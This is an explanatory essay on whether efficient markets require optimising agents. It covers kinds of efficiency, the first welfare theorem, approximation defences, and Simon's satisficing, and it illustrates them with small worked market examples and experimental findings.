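# Do efficient markets need agents who optimise? Bounded rationality, satisficing and the approximation defences

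## What "efficient" and "optimise" mean in this question

Economists have long held that a competitive market, one in which many buyers and sellers take prices as given, uses resources efficiently. The standard proof assumes that every participant chooses the best option they can afford, which real people often cannot do. For a shopper choosing among thousands of products sold in whole units, finding the best option is a problem that, in its general form, no known computer program can solve in reasonable time. Yet many markets work well. In *The importance of structural rationality*, the experimental economist Sunder cites thousands of laboratory experiments in which people who do not know the supply and demand curves still end up trading at the price that theory predicts.

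This puzzle has several possible explanations. The proof may assume more than efficiency requires, or people may come close enough to the best choice that the difference does not matter. The markets that economists have seen work well may also be mostly ones in which choosing is easy. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what "efficient" and "optimise" mean, and economists use both words in more than one sense.

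### Allocative, Pareto and informational efficiency

A market's allocative efficiency is the total gain from its trades divided by the largest total that any set of trades could have produced. When a buyer who values a good at 10 buys it from a seller whose cost is 7, the trade creates a gain, or surplus, of 3, and the price only settles how the two split it. Niu and Parsons (2013), in *Maximizing Matching in Double-sided Auctions*, write allocative efficiency as P<sub>a</sub>/P<sub>e</sub>, the traders' actual total profit over the total profit available at the equilibrium price (the price at which supply equals demand). The measure ignores distribution, so a market can be 100% efficient while the sellers take nearly all the surplus.

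A state is Pareto efficient when no change could make one person better off without making somebody else worse off. The standard proof uses this sense of "efficient" and also assumes, among other things, stable preferences, no effects on third parties and equal access to information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013), these strict conditions never hold in practice. Pareto efficiency is a yes-or-no property, whereas allocative efficiency comes in degrees. The two notions nearly coincide when people can pay one another. According to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Pareto efficiency then often leaves only one possible allocation of the goods, though the money can still be divided in different ways. When people cannot pay one another, many very different allocations may be Pareto efficient.

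Informational efficiency is a property of prices, mostly those of shares and other assets. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information, so that nobody can use that information to earn more than the normal return for the risk. He distinguished tests by the information they cover: past prices alone (the weak form), everything obviously public (the semi-strong form), or also what only some groups know (the strong form). Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* describes how competition produces efficiency. If a signal suggests that a share will be worth more later, traders buy it and bid up the price until the signal is no longer worth anything to them. Fama showed that prices would fully reflect information if trading cost nothing, information were free and everyone agreed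 on its implications. He stressed that these conditions are not necessary, and that it may be enough for "sufficient numbers" of investors to have ready access to the information.

According to a Reserve Bank of Australia survey, *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), economists seem to have chosen the word "efficient" for this property partly because of its link with the good use of resources. Accurate share prices help firms decide what to build and investors decide what to own. But the link is loose, and according to an Econlib encyclopedia entry, the term does not have its usual economic meaning here, which is that benefits minus costs are as large as possible. Suppose two investors who value a share equally trade it at the wrong price. One gains exactly what the other loses, so the total surplus does not change. The misallocation comes later, for instance when a company with an overpriced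 share raises money too cheaply and builds a factory it should not have built.

Whether efficiency requires people to optimise may depend on the kind of efficiency. Allocative efficiency in the market for a single good requires only that the right people trade. Pareto efficiency across a whole economy requires that people hold the right combinations of goods, which are much harder to find. Informational efficiency requires that somebody has worked out what the information implies and has the money to act on it.

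### What optimising demands

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational agent of economic theory as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to solve the problem of finding the best one. This description suggests exhaustive optimisation, which means comparing all the available options and choosing the best. Two much weaker requirements are easily confused with it. The first is preferring more to less, which leads someone to take the better of two known options. The second is the no-loss rule, also called individual rationality, which only requires people to refuse trades that would leave them worse off.

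Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021), in *The complexity of the consumer problem*, tell a story that separates these demands. John buys a coffee and a newspaper every morning for a little over $3, then takes public transport to work. He dislikes the commute but believes he cannot afford a car. His friend Mary, who has just financed one for $99 a month, points out that his coffee and newspaper cost about the same. John gives up the coffee and buys the car. Mary told him nothing new about cars, prices or his own tastes. John refused losses all along, and he preferred the better option as soon as he compared the two. But he had not compared every combination of goods that his income could buy.

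Nobody could do that for a real budget. With n products, each of which a consumer either buys or does not, there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, which is 1,024 for ten products and more than a billion for thirty. Gilboa and his co-authors note that a large number of options does not by itself make a problem hard, because many such problems have shortcuts that find the best option without listing the rest. They prove something stronger about a consumer who wants a set of functions (phone calls, email, music, photographs) and can choose among gadgets that each provide some of them. Deciding whether any affordable combination provides all the functions is NP-complete. A proposed combination can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly when the list of products is long. A fast method for this problem would also yield fast methods for thousands of others that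 have no known one. They also prove that the problem is NP-complete for the ordinary textbook consumer, who has a budget and a well-behaved utility function (a formula that scores each combination), provided that the goods come in whole units.

This matches what people do in experiments. Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods*, cite an earlier study in which 20 participants chose among ten items under a limit on the total. Individually, participants looked at only 3.6% of the feasible combinations, a few dozen at most, but together they covered 42.1%.

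The hardness result concerns the general problem, though, and particular cases may be easy. Gilboa and his co-authors themselves think that optimising is a reasonable description of a graduate student living on $25,000 a year, for whom rent and food leave few combinations to consider. The description is doubtful once the student becomes a well-paid professor. The standard proof also requires people to end up with the best option, but not to reach it by any particular procedure. *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* proves that, in consumer theory, making choices that fit the theory can be easier than solving the optimisation problem by which the theory defines them. This leaves room for as-if optimisation, meaning behaviour that an optimising model predicts well although nobody does the optimising. Economists who rely on it still have to explain how people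 arrive at good choices without the calculation.

### A market with four buyers and four sellers

A small example illustrates these distinctions. Four buyers each want one unit of a good, and they value it at 10, 8, 6 and 4. Four sellers can each supply one unit, at costs of 1, 3, 5 and 7. "Buyer 10" is the buyer who values the unit at 10, and "seller 1" is the seller whose cost is 1.

At any price between 5 and 6, buyers 10, 8 and 6 want to buy and sellers 1, 3 and 5 want to sell. Three units change hands and the market clears, so this is a competitive equilibrium. The buyers' values total 24 and the sellers' costs total 9, which leaves a surplus of 15. No other set of trades yields more, because any further trade would have to include buyer 4, who values the good below the equilibrium price, or seller 7, whose cost is above it. Niu and Parsons call buyer 4 and seller 7 extra-marginal traders,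 and the six who trade in equilibrium intra-marginal. The surplus is the same however those six are paired.

Now suppose that the traders pair off differently. Buyer 10 buys from seller 7, buyer 8 from seller 5, buyer 6 from seller 3 and buyer 4 from seller 1. Every pair gains 3, and if each pair splits this equally, all eight traders gain 1.50. There are more trades than in equilibrium and nobody makes a loss, but the total surplus is only 12, or 80% of the maximum. Niu and Parsons study ways of matching traders that produce this kind of outcome on purpose, because a market operator who charges a flat fee per transaction earns more from four trades than from three.

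The four trades are also not Pareto efficient. Buyer 4 holds a unit worth 4 to him, while seller 7 is about to spend 7 to supply one to buyer 10. If seller 7 instead bought buyer 4's unit for 5.50 and passed it on to buyer 10, buyer 4 and seller 7 would each be 1.50 better off, and the surplus would rise to 15. Sunder notes that such resale and subcontracting would undo the misallocation, but they take time and money in real markets, and laboratory markets usually forbid them.

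Dan Gode and Sunder traced lost surplus to three causes: traders accept losses, traders fail to agree on profitable deals, and extra-marginal traders displace intra-marginal ones. All three can occur in the small market.

| What happens | Surplus | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers 10, 8 and 6 buy from sellers 1, 3 and 5 | 15 | 100% |
| Buyer 6 and seller 5 fail to agree; the other two trades go ahead | 14 | 93% |
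| Buyer 4 gets a unit that buyer 6 would have bought | 13 | 87% |
| The three equilibrium trades, plus a loss-making one between buyer 4 and seller 7 | 12 | 80% |
| Four trades, each good for both sides | 12 | 80% |

The no-loss rule excludes only the fourth row. On its own it doesn't guarantee any surplus, since eight traders who refuse every offer never make a loss. But if the traders also keep trading until no profitable deal remains, the surplus in this market is at least 12, or 80% of the maximum, whichever deals they make. That minimum depends on the particular numbers, but nobody has to optimise to reach it.

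The example takes the buyers' values as fixed. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns them. Outside it, what a coffee is worth to John depends on what else he could do with the money, which he had not worked out. The coffee market could be 100% efficient, measured by the values people bring to it, even if many of its customers would be better off with a different combination of goods. High allocative efficiency in one market is therefore weaker evidence about the efficiency of a whole economy than it may seem.

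### Three things that can be approximate

Defenders of the standard theory often reply that it need only be approximately true. They may mean that a person's choice, the equilibrium or the surplus is close to what the theory predicts, and debates often fail to distinguish these claims.

A near-optimal choice has a payoff only slightly below the best possible. If the price is 5.50 and buyer 6 stays at home, she gives up 0.50.

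In an approximate equilibrium, markets almost clear, or nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing what they do. The idea is useful because an exact equilibrium sometimes does not exist. Bossaerts and colleagues give the example of two people who want the same single item, value it equally and have equal budgets smaller than that value. At any price within the budget both want the item, and at any higher price neither can pay, so no price makes demand equal supply. Some theorists respond by accepting markets that clear only approximately, though there usually have to be many traders for the mismatch to be proportionally small.

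The surplus that the market realises is approximately right when allocative efficiency is close to 100%.

None of these guarantees the others. Suppose buyer 10 pays 9 to seller 5, buyer 8 pays 4 to seller 3 and buyer 6 pays 2 to seller 1. The right six people have traded, so the surplus is 15 and allocative efficiency is 100%. But identical units have sold for 9, 4 and 2, so there is no common price, and buyer 10 has done badly, since she could have outbid buyer 6 for the unit that went for 2. A choice can also be closer to optimal for the person than for the market. When buyer 6 stays at home, she loses 0.50 and seller 5 loses another 0.50 because he misses a sale, so the market loses twice as much as she does. Anyone who argues that small individual errors cause only a small loss of efficiency has to show that these losses to others do not add up to a large one.

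Economists have answered the question in five main ways. On the textbook view, markets are efficient because people choose the best option open to them, and efficiency is in doubt where they do not. Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for choice with limited information, time and computing power. He argued that people satisfice, searching until they find an option that is good enough, and that theory should start from there. Others rely on selection, arguing that competition drives out firms and traders that choose badly, and that those that remain behave as if they had optimised. A fourth group thinks market performance depends mostly on prices, budgets and trading rules, and so expects markets to perform well even when the people in them choose poorly. The last group accepts that people miss the best option but argues that they usually miss it by too little to matter.

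## The view that efficiency rests on optimising agents

The textbook view has a proof behind it. The first welfare theorem states that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. It has six premises:

- Everyone takes prices as given.
- Markets are complete, meaning that everything people care about has a market and a price.
- There are no externalities, meaning that nobody's choices directly affect other people's wellbeing or production.
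- People always want a little more of something.
- Each person buys the best combination of goods they can afford.
- Supply equals demand in every market.

Lecture slides titled *GE Analysis* (2025) conclude that any inefficiency in a market economy must come from a violation of the assumptions. Monopolists violate price-taking, polluters cause externalities, and public goods lack a market. On the textbook view, people who choose badly also violate the assumptions.

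### The proof

Suppose people in an economy only exchange goods that already exist, and each person's income is the market value of what they start with. Suppose also that a different division of the same goods would make at least one person better off than in equilibrium and nobody worse off.

1. Anyone who prefers their bundle in the proposed division could not have afforded it. Otherwise they would have bought it, or something better still.
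2. Anyone who likes the two bundles equally would need at least their whole income to buy the proposed one. If it cost less, they could have bought it, spent the change on a little more of something, and done better than they did.
3. The proposed division therefore costs more in total than everyone's income combined. But it contains the same goods at the same prices, so it must cost exactly that much. No such division exists.

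Let p stand for the prices, e<sub>i</sub> for what person i starts with and y<sub>i</sub> for what the proposal would give them. Step 1 gives p·y<sub>i</sub> > p·e<sub>i</sub> for at least one person and step 2 gives p·y<sub>i</sub> ≥ p·e<sub>i</sub> for the rest. Adding these up gives a contradiction, because the y<sub>i</sub> and the e<sub>i</sub> have the same total. If the economy also has firms, the proof also needs the premise that they maximise profit.

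Steps 1 and 2 rely on optimal choice. John, the commuter who eventually gave up his coffee and newspaper for a car, shows how step 1 can fail. Before he spoke to Mary, he could afford a bundle he preferred to his own but had not bought it.

The proof needs very little else. It holds for any number of people, however odd their tastes. Each person needs to know only the prices and their own tastes and budget. Friedrich Hayek, quoted in Angeletos and Sastry's *Inattentive Economies* (2024), thought the most significant fact about the price system was "how little the individual participants need to know". The conclusion is stronger when people can pay each other in money that is worth the same to all of them. According to *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026), the equilibrium then produces the largest possible total surplus, because payments cancel out when everyone's gains are added together.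 That is why the equilibrium trades in the market with four buyers and four sellers had an allocative efficiency of 100%.

The theorem does not explain how prices reach equilibrium, and equilibrium prices can be hard to compute. In the usual story, an imaginary coordinator raises and lowers prices until supply meets demand. Deride, Jofré and Rockafellar (2023), in *Reaching an equilibrium of prices and holdings of goods through direct buying and selling*, object that no real market works this way.

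### What bad choices destroy

A person's marginal rate of substitution between two goods is the most of one that they would give up for a little more of the other. People who choose the best bundle they can afford keep adjusting until this rate equals the price ratio. Since they all face the same prices, their rates are equal, and no two of them can gain by swapping. If some people choose badly, their rates may differ.

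Suppose Nina and Omar each have 3.5 kilos of coffee and 5 kilos of rice. Each scores a bundle by multiplying the two amounts, so both start with a score of 17.5. Each person's marginal rate of substitution is their rice divided by their coffee. If both notice prices, the market clears when a kilo of coffee costs 1.43 kilos of rice, and neither wants to trade.

Now suppose that Nina still believes coffee and rice exchange one for one, as they used to. The market clears at a coffee price of 2. Omar sells coffee until he has 3 kilos of coffee and 6 kilos of rice, and Nina ends up with 4 kilos of each. Her marginal rate is 1 and his is 2. If she sold him half a kilo of coffee for 0.75 kilos of rice, both would gain, so the equilibrium is not Pareto efficient. Nina's score has also dropped to 16, which is lower than if she had not traded at all.

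The example is a simple case of a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix, in which consumers have a usual price in mind and notice only a fraction m of any departure from it. A consumer with m = 0.5 reacts to a price rise of 2 as if it were 1. Otherwise consumers choose sensibly and stay within their budgets. Gabaix proves that, when everyone consumes some of every good, the equilibrium is Pareto efficient if and only if all consumers perceive the same relative prices. Since people usually differ in what they notice, he concludes that the first welfare theorem generally fails.

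The second welfare theorem generally fails too. Under this theorem, a government can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation by redistributing income and then letting people trade. In Gabaix's model, a single set of posted prices would have to lead people who each misread it differently to choose the intended allocation. With more than two consumers or more than two goods, this is usually impossible.

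### When everyone makes the same mistake

Gabaix's condition does not require anyone to perceive prices correctly. Suppose that Nina and Omar both notice half of any price change. The price of coffee then has to rise to 1.86 before it looks like 1.43 to them, and at that point neither wants to trade.

| Who notices the change in price | Price of coffee (kilos of rice) | Nina's coffee and rice | Omar's coffee and rice | Pareto efficient? |
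|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, fully | 1.43 | 3.5 and 5 | 3.5 and 5 | Yes |
| Only Omar | 2.00 | 4 and 4 | 3 and 6 | No |
| Both, by half | 1.86 | 3.5 and 5 | 3.5 and 5 | Yes |

The proof still works in the last row if the prices people perceive replace the posted ones. At those prices, anything that Nina or Omar would prefer costs more than what they have. Because they perceive the same prices, the sum in step 3 leads to the same contradiction. So optimal choice at the actual prices is sufficient for efficient exchange but not necessary.

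Consumers' shared mistake about the price leaves the existing goods efficiently allocated among them, but it causes too much land to be used for coffee unless farmers misread the price by as much. A farmer who sees the true price of 1.86 will give up 1.60 kilos of rice to grow one more kilo of coffee, which consumers value at only 1.43 kilos of rice.

Shared mistakes are probably uncommon. Somebody who drinks six cups of coffee a day has more reason to watch its price than somebody who buys one jar a year. In practice, the exception weakens the textbook view only slightly.

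A more serious challenge is that Nina may not have made a mistake. Checking prices takes effort, and she may have judged correctly that it was not worth the trouble. Angeletos and Sastry add costly attention to the standard model and count the effort people save as part of their welfare. They prove a version of the first welfare theorem that holds however inattentive people are, provided that attention costs satisfy a condition they call invariance. Roughly, the cost of learning something must depend on how much a person learns and not on the form in which the information comes. They treat attention costs as part of people's preferences, which turns the economy into a "twin" whose members are fully attentive but have different tastes, and then apply the standard argument to the twin.

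Without invariance, one person's attention can make another's decisions harder. For example, suppose similar prices are hard to tell apart. If everyone pays close attention, price movements stay small and are therefore hard to see. Everyone could be better off if they all paid less attention and prices moved more. Angeletos and Sastry call this a cognitive externality. They think it matters in practice because the standard formula for the cost of attention, which satisfies invariance, conflicts with laboratory and field evidence. Their theorem also assumes that people can insure themselves against their own lapses of attention, which they concede is unrealistic.

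This preserves the theorem without requiring people to choose the best goods, but they must still choose the best amount of attention to give, which could be harder.

### Trading until nothing is left to gain

A different argument drops the requirement of optimal choice. If an allocation is not Pareto efficient, some group of people could improve on it by trading. If people make every such trade as soon as it is available, and trading costs nothing, trading can stop only at a Pareto-efficient allocation. Each person only has to compare what they have with what a proposed trade would give them, without finding the best option.

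*A Stochastic Decentralized Resource Allocation Process* (Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter, 1975) studies people who make random bids but never accept a position worse than their last agreement. When the bids are compatible, they become the new agreement. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions and without externalities, this process converges to a Pareto-efficient allocation with probability one. The result holds even for some economies with indivisible goods, where a competitive equilibrium may not exist. Because of this result, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2011) forbids resale in its simulated markets "to avoid trivialities".

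Random bidding may take a very long time. Deride and his co-authors model people as slightly more sensible. Each person has a threshold price for each good, the amount of money that a little more of it is worth to them. If two people with thresholds of 5 and 3 meet, a small sale at any price in between benefits both. As long as every person and every good keeps getting a turn, the thresholds converge to common prices and the holdings to a Pareto-efficient allocation. *Efficient allocations in double auction markets* (Pennanen, 2020) proves a similar result for repeated double auctions, in which trade stops exactly when the current holdings are Pareto efficient.

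The outcome of the process depends on who happens to meet whom. In the simulations by Deride and colleagues, the same starting goods led to different final allocations and prices in different runs. These prices would match the textbook equilibrium prices for those starting goods only by accident.

A defender of the textbook view can correctly reply that once all thresholds agree, everybody holds the best bundle they could buy at those prices. The end state is then a competitive equilibrium in which nobody wants to trade. Efficient outcomes in these models therefore look as if people had optimised, even though they only ever compared a small trade with no trade.

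In the models, goods come in any quantity and each extra unit is worth less than the last, so a person who cannot improve by a small step cannot improve by a large one either. John's case is different because he could not have bought a small piece of a car by giving up one newspaper a week. A person in his position could be right to refuse every small change and still be far from the best bundle he could afford.

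### Trades that nobody finds

The argument also assumes that somebody finds every improving trade, including those that need many people at once. Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, show with a small example how much this assumes. Suppose that Ada has an apple and a loaf of bread, Bruno has a loaf and a cheese, and Clara has a cheese and an apple. Each values one good at 2, another at 1 and the third at nothing:

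| | Holds | Values at 2 | Values at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | apple, bread | apple | bread |
| Bruno | bread, cheese | bread | cheese |
| Clara | cheese, apple | cheese | apple |

Ada would like Clara's apple, but she has only bread to offer, and Clara does not want bread. The other two pairs are stuck in the same way. If Ada gives her bread to Bruno, Bruno gives his cheese to Clara and Clara gives her apple to Ada, each of them goes from 3 to 4, but people who trade only in pairs will not find this exchange.

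Money solves the problem. If all three have some, Ada can sell her bread to Bruno for 1.50 and buy Clara's apple for 1.50, and Clara can buy Bruno's cheese for the same price. Each sale benefits both sides, and everyone ends up with as much money as they had before. Goldman and Starr, building on earlier theorems, explain that trade in pairs is enough if everyone holds some of a good that they all value, or if one trader holds some of every good and can act as an intermediary. Otherwise it may not be enough. They also point out that most people do not consume most goods.

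*Decentralized Convergence to Equilibrium Prices in Trading Networks* proves a related result for markets in which people can trade only with their neighbours in a network. Uncoordinated negotiations between neighbours reach equilibrium prices if the network is a tree, so it has no circles like the one that joins Ada, Bruno and Clara, or if it is otherwise very sparse.

Even with money, trade may not reach an efficient outcome when goods are worth more together. Suppose a builder would pay 10 for two neighbouring plots but has no use for either alone, and each owner values their plot at 3. A deal between all three would create a surplus of 4, but no sale of a single plot makes both sides better off. To buy the plots one at a time, the builder has to take a loss on the first and hope that the second owner does not then demand nearly 10.

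Such deals quickly become harder to find as the number of people involved grows. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs, 166 million groups of three and more than 10<sup>23</sup> groups of ten. Random search can also miss a deal forever. Hurwicz and his co-authors give an example with two traders in which the only bids that improve the allocation lie along a line in a two-dimensional space of possible bids. A random draw hits that line with probability zero, so the process never reaches the efficient allocation.

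Two people who have found each other may still fail to agree. Buyer 6 and seller 5 from the earlier example could share a surplus of 1, but suppose neither knows the other's number. The buyer offers 5.20, hoping the seller's cost is low. The seller asks for 5.80, hoping the buyer is keen, and they part without a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that when valuations are private, in general no bargaining procedure that people would join voluntarily can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

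In this case, optimising causes the problem. Two naive traders who stated their true values would have made the deal, and Pennanen's proof that repeated auctions become efficient assumes such bidders. The first welfare theorem avoids the problem by assuming price-taking consumers, who optimise over what to buy but never try to influence the price.

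## Simon's view: people search until an option is good enough

The first welfare theorem assumes that people already hold the best bundle they can afford, and its proof does not explain how they found it. Herbert Simon modelled how people search in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*.

### Taking the first good offer

Simon's main example is somebody selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. The seller cannot pick the best offer, since it may not have arrived yet, but can decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much.

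The general procedure has four parts:

1. The person looks at options one after another.
2. They compare each option with their aspiration level, the payoff they count as good enough.
3. They take the first option that reaches the level and stop looking.
4. The level changes with experience. It rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

Simon used the term satisficing for searching until an option is good enough. The level that counts as good enough can change as people search. If it couldn't, someone who wanted $30,000 for a house worth half that would search forever. As the level falls, some offer eventually becomes acceptable. If the level rises with success, fewer options qualify, so the choice gets closer to the best one.

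Simon answered the objection that a seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory, by pointing out that the seller may never have both offers at once. He also thought that people often lack a single scale on which to rank their options. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. A satisficer can set a minimum for each, without the formula an optimiser needs to combine them into one score.

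The procedure can greatly shorten the search. In the middle of a chess game, eight moves by each player can unfold in about 10<sup>24</sup> ways. Simon looked only for moves that led to a clearly won position, and in two test positions he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. The method works only if enough of the winning positions are easy to recognise.

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon shifted his focus from the chooser to the environment. He showed how an animal with a few simple rules could survive in an uncertain environment while meeting several needs that can't be measured on a common scale. *Simon's Models of My Life* (Collins, 2012) quotes his later comment that natural selection only predicts that survivors will be "fit enough", meaning fitter than the competitors they beat.

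### Good choices and good ways of choosing

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) distinguished substantive from procedural rationality. A substantively rational choice is the right one for the person's goals and circumstances. Procedural rationality is the person's ability to find a good choice with the knowledge and computing power they have.

In the textbook theory of the firm, the distinction makes no difference. A manager who knows the cost and revenue at every level of output can find the most profitable level with elementary calculus. An economist can do the same calculation and predict the firm's output without asking how the manager decides. But real managers can usually only guess how much more they would sell at a lower price. They also have to invent products, schedule the factory and organise the selling.

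In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced his interest in the problem to a study he made in 1934–5 of Milwaukee's public playgrounds. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds together and argued continually about how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have shifted money until the last dollar did equal good in both uses. The officials could not do this, because nobody could measure the good done by either kind of spending. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green oasis in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place for children to play together.

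John, the commuter from the earlier example, made a substantively irrational choice by a fairly reasonable procedure. Few people re-examine a $3 habit every morning, and he could not have known that doing so would get him a car. But the first welfare theorem requires substantive rationality, so a reasonable procedure is not enough.

### Is satisficing only optimising with search costs?

Many economists accept that searching is costly and conclude that satisficing is a form of optimal choice. In George Stigler's 1961 theory, a used-car buyer keeps searching until the expected saving from a little more search no longer covers its cost. A buyer who stops at that point has made no mistake, even if a cheaper car was available.

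Optimising and satisficing theories can predict the same behaviour. Suppose that each offer for a house is equally likely to be any amount between $10,000 and $20,000, and that attracting another offer costs the seller $200. If the seller already has an offer of r, one more offer raises the best offer by (20,000 − r)²/20,000 on average. This equals the $200 cost when r = $18,000, so the best policy is to take the first offer of at least $18,000. A satisficer with an aspiration level of $18,000 does the same.

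The predictions differ when circumstances change. If the cost of attracting an offer drops to $50, the optimal threshold rises at once to $19,000, but the satisficer's level changes only as offers turn out better or worse than expected.

The optimiser also needs to know much more. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out the optimal rule for a seller with limited time. Each day, the seller should refuse any offer below the price they could expect by waiting and continuing to choose optimally. To find these thresholds, the seller works backwards from the last day.

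Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, waiting costs nothing, and the seller must take the third offer if they refuse the first two. The third offer averages $15,000, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above that. Half the time the second offer is above $15,000, and it then averages $17,500. Otherwise the seller refuses it and gets $15,000 on average. Refusing the first offer is therefore worth $16,250 on average, so the seller should accept a first offer above that amount.

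| Lowest acceptable offer on days one and two | Average sale price |
|---|---|
| $16,250, then $15,000 (optimal) | $16,953 |
| $15,000 on both days | $16,875 |
| $19,000 on both days | $15,855 |
| Any offer | $15,000 |

A satisficer who happens to aim for $15,000 gets only $78 less than under the optimal rule, but one who aims for $19,000 gets about $1,100 less. Finding the optimal thresholds requires what Simon called "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of future offers. His satisficer starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities.

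A defender of optimising might reply that the seller could study the market until more accuracy is no longer worth the effort. In his Nobel lecture, Simon objected that such theories require more calculation, not less, because people also have to work out whether more calculation is worth the effort.

The objection leads to a regress. How long John should spend on his budget depends on how much the extra time would improve it, which he can only learn by thinking about it. He must then decide how long to think about that, and so on. An optimising theory has to stop at some level and assume that the person already knows the answer there.

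The regress does not show that people choose badly. Experience can teach them when to stop searching, and Simon conceded that in the long run a satisficer whose aspirations adapt might choose as well as an optimiser who takes search costs into account. But this reply gives up the claim that people calculate how long to search, and experience can train them to stop at about the right point only if conditions are fairly stable and feedback is useful. John's daily coffee purchases taught him nothing about the car he had not bought, and most people get few chances to learn from selling a house because they do it only a few times in their lives.

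### Twenty people packing a knapsack

The theories also predict when people stop searching. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) tested these predictions against the behaviour of the 20 participants mentioned earlier, who each looked at only 3.6% of the feasible combinations.

Participants saw items on a screen, each with a value and a weight, and had to choose the most valuable set that stayed within a weight limit. A shopper with a fixed budget faces the same problem, with prices in place of weights. Each participant attempted eight such problems twice, with four minutes per attempt, and earned up to $4 per attempt, depending on the value of the set they submitted.

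Participants found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, and the sets they submitted were worth on average 97.4% of the best one. The second figure overstates their skill, because filling the knapsack at random until nothing more fits would have achieved 85.3%. Participants closed about four-fifths of the gap between that and the best set. They also seem to have been mostly unaware when they had found the best set, since 31.2% of those who found it on their first attempt missed it on the second.

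The average gain from searching soon fell to zero, but participants kept searching and spent most of their time without improving. Someone weighing the burden of searching against the gains should have stopped earlier. Participants evidently found searching burdensome, since they nearly always submitted before time ran out.

Murawski and Bossaerts argue that an aspiration level does not explain this behaviour either. People with such a level should stop right after the improvement that reaches it, or carry on until time runs out if it is too high to reach, but participants mostly did neither.

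This is good evidence against a fixed aspiration level, but in Simon's theory the level falls when search goes badly. A participant who had stopped finding improvements might gradually lower their aspiration level until the best set so far seemed good enough, and then submit it. They would search for a long time without success and still finish early, as most participants did. But a level that can fall at any speed is compatible with almost any stopping time, so such an experiment can test the theory only if the theory specifies how fast the level falls.

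Simon's evidence from businesses has a similar weakness. He reported that almost all case studies of decisions in firms were consistent with his model, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to use them to test it formally.

The experiment also matters for Angeletos and Sastry's version of the welfare theorem, which requires inattentive people to choose the best use of their attention. Murawski and Bossaerts point out that choosing what to attend to is itself a knapsack problem, and they doubt that people can carry out the optimal policy.

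### Satisficers in the market with four buyers and four sellers

People who satisfice can still trade efficiently, depending on their aspirations and how they meet. In the earlier market, where each trader's number is their value or cost, the largest possible surplus is 15.

Suppose everyone can trade at a posted price of 5.50 and wants to gain at least 1. The buyers who value the good at 10 and 8 trade with the sellers whose costs are 1 and 3. The buyer at 6 and the seller at 5 would gain only 0.50 each, so they stay out, and the total surplus is 14. If everyone wants to gain at least 3, only the buyer at 10 and the seller at 1 trade, and the surplus falls to 9.

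Now suppose there is no posted price and people meet in pairs. Two people agree on a price whenever some price would satisfy both, then leave the market. Trading ends when no such pair remains.

With an aspiration of 1.50, people can make the four trades that give all eight of them exactly 1.50 but produce a surplus of only 12. Buyer 10 then pays 8.50 to seller 7 for something that buyer 4 gets for 2.50. If different people meet, the same aspirations can produce a surplus of 15, for example when buyer 10 meets seller 3, buyer 8 meets seller 5, and buyer 6 meets seller 1.

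| Gain that every trader wants | Surplus at a posted price of 5.50 | Surplus when people meet in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 1 or 1.50 | 14 | 11 to 15 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 or 14 |

At the posted price, surplus is lost only because people want too much. When people meet in pairs, surplus can also be lost because they want too little, as when buyer 10 settles for seller 7 and stops looking. Raising everyone's aspiration from 1.50 to 2 prevents buyer 4 and seller 7 from trading with anyone and raises the lowest possible surplus from 11 to 12.

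Adjusting aspirations helps in both markets, but in different ways. If the posted-price market opens every day, buyer 6 and seller 5 fall short of their aspirations and lower them. Once they will accept 0.50 each, the surplus is 15. After the four paired trades, everyone has met their aspirations, so the result improves only if people who found a good deal easily start to expect a better one.

Satisficing also undermines the argument that people will keep trading until they reach a Pareto-efficient allocation. After the four paired trades, buyer 4 and seller 7 would both gain if buyer 4 resold his unit to seller 7, but both are already content, so neither has a reason to look for another trade.

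### When everybody satisfices

In many situations, the payoff from a choice depends on what others choose. In *Satisficing Equilibrium*, Pradelski and Tarbush (2026) study which outcomes are stable when people in such situations do not optimise. Stability usually means a pure Nash equilibrium, in which each person's action is the best response to everybody else's. In a satisficing equilibrium, each person's action only has to be among their best k responses, where k may differ from person to person. For example, somebody who examines any nine of their ten options and takes the best of those always ends up with one of the top two, so k is 2.

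Pradelski and Tarbush illustrate this with a game in which two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Both get what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. The best reply is always to ask for one less than the other player, except that the best reply to 11 is 20, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium. If both players settle for either of their best two responses, three outcomes are stable: both ask for 20, or either one asks for 20 and the other for 19. In an earlier experiment by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, people did tend to ask for high amounts.

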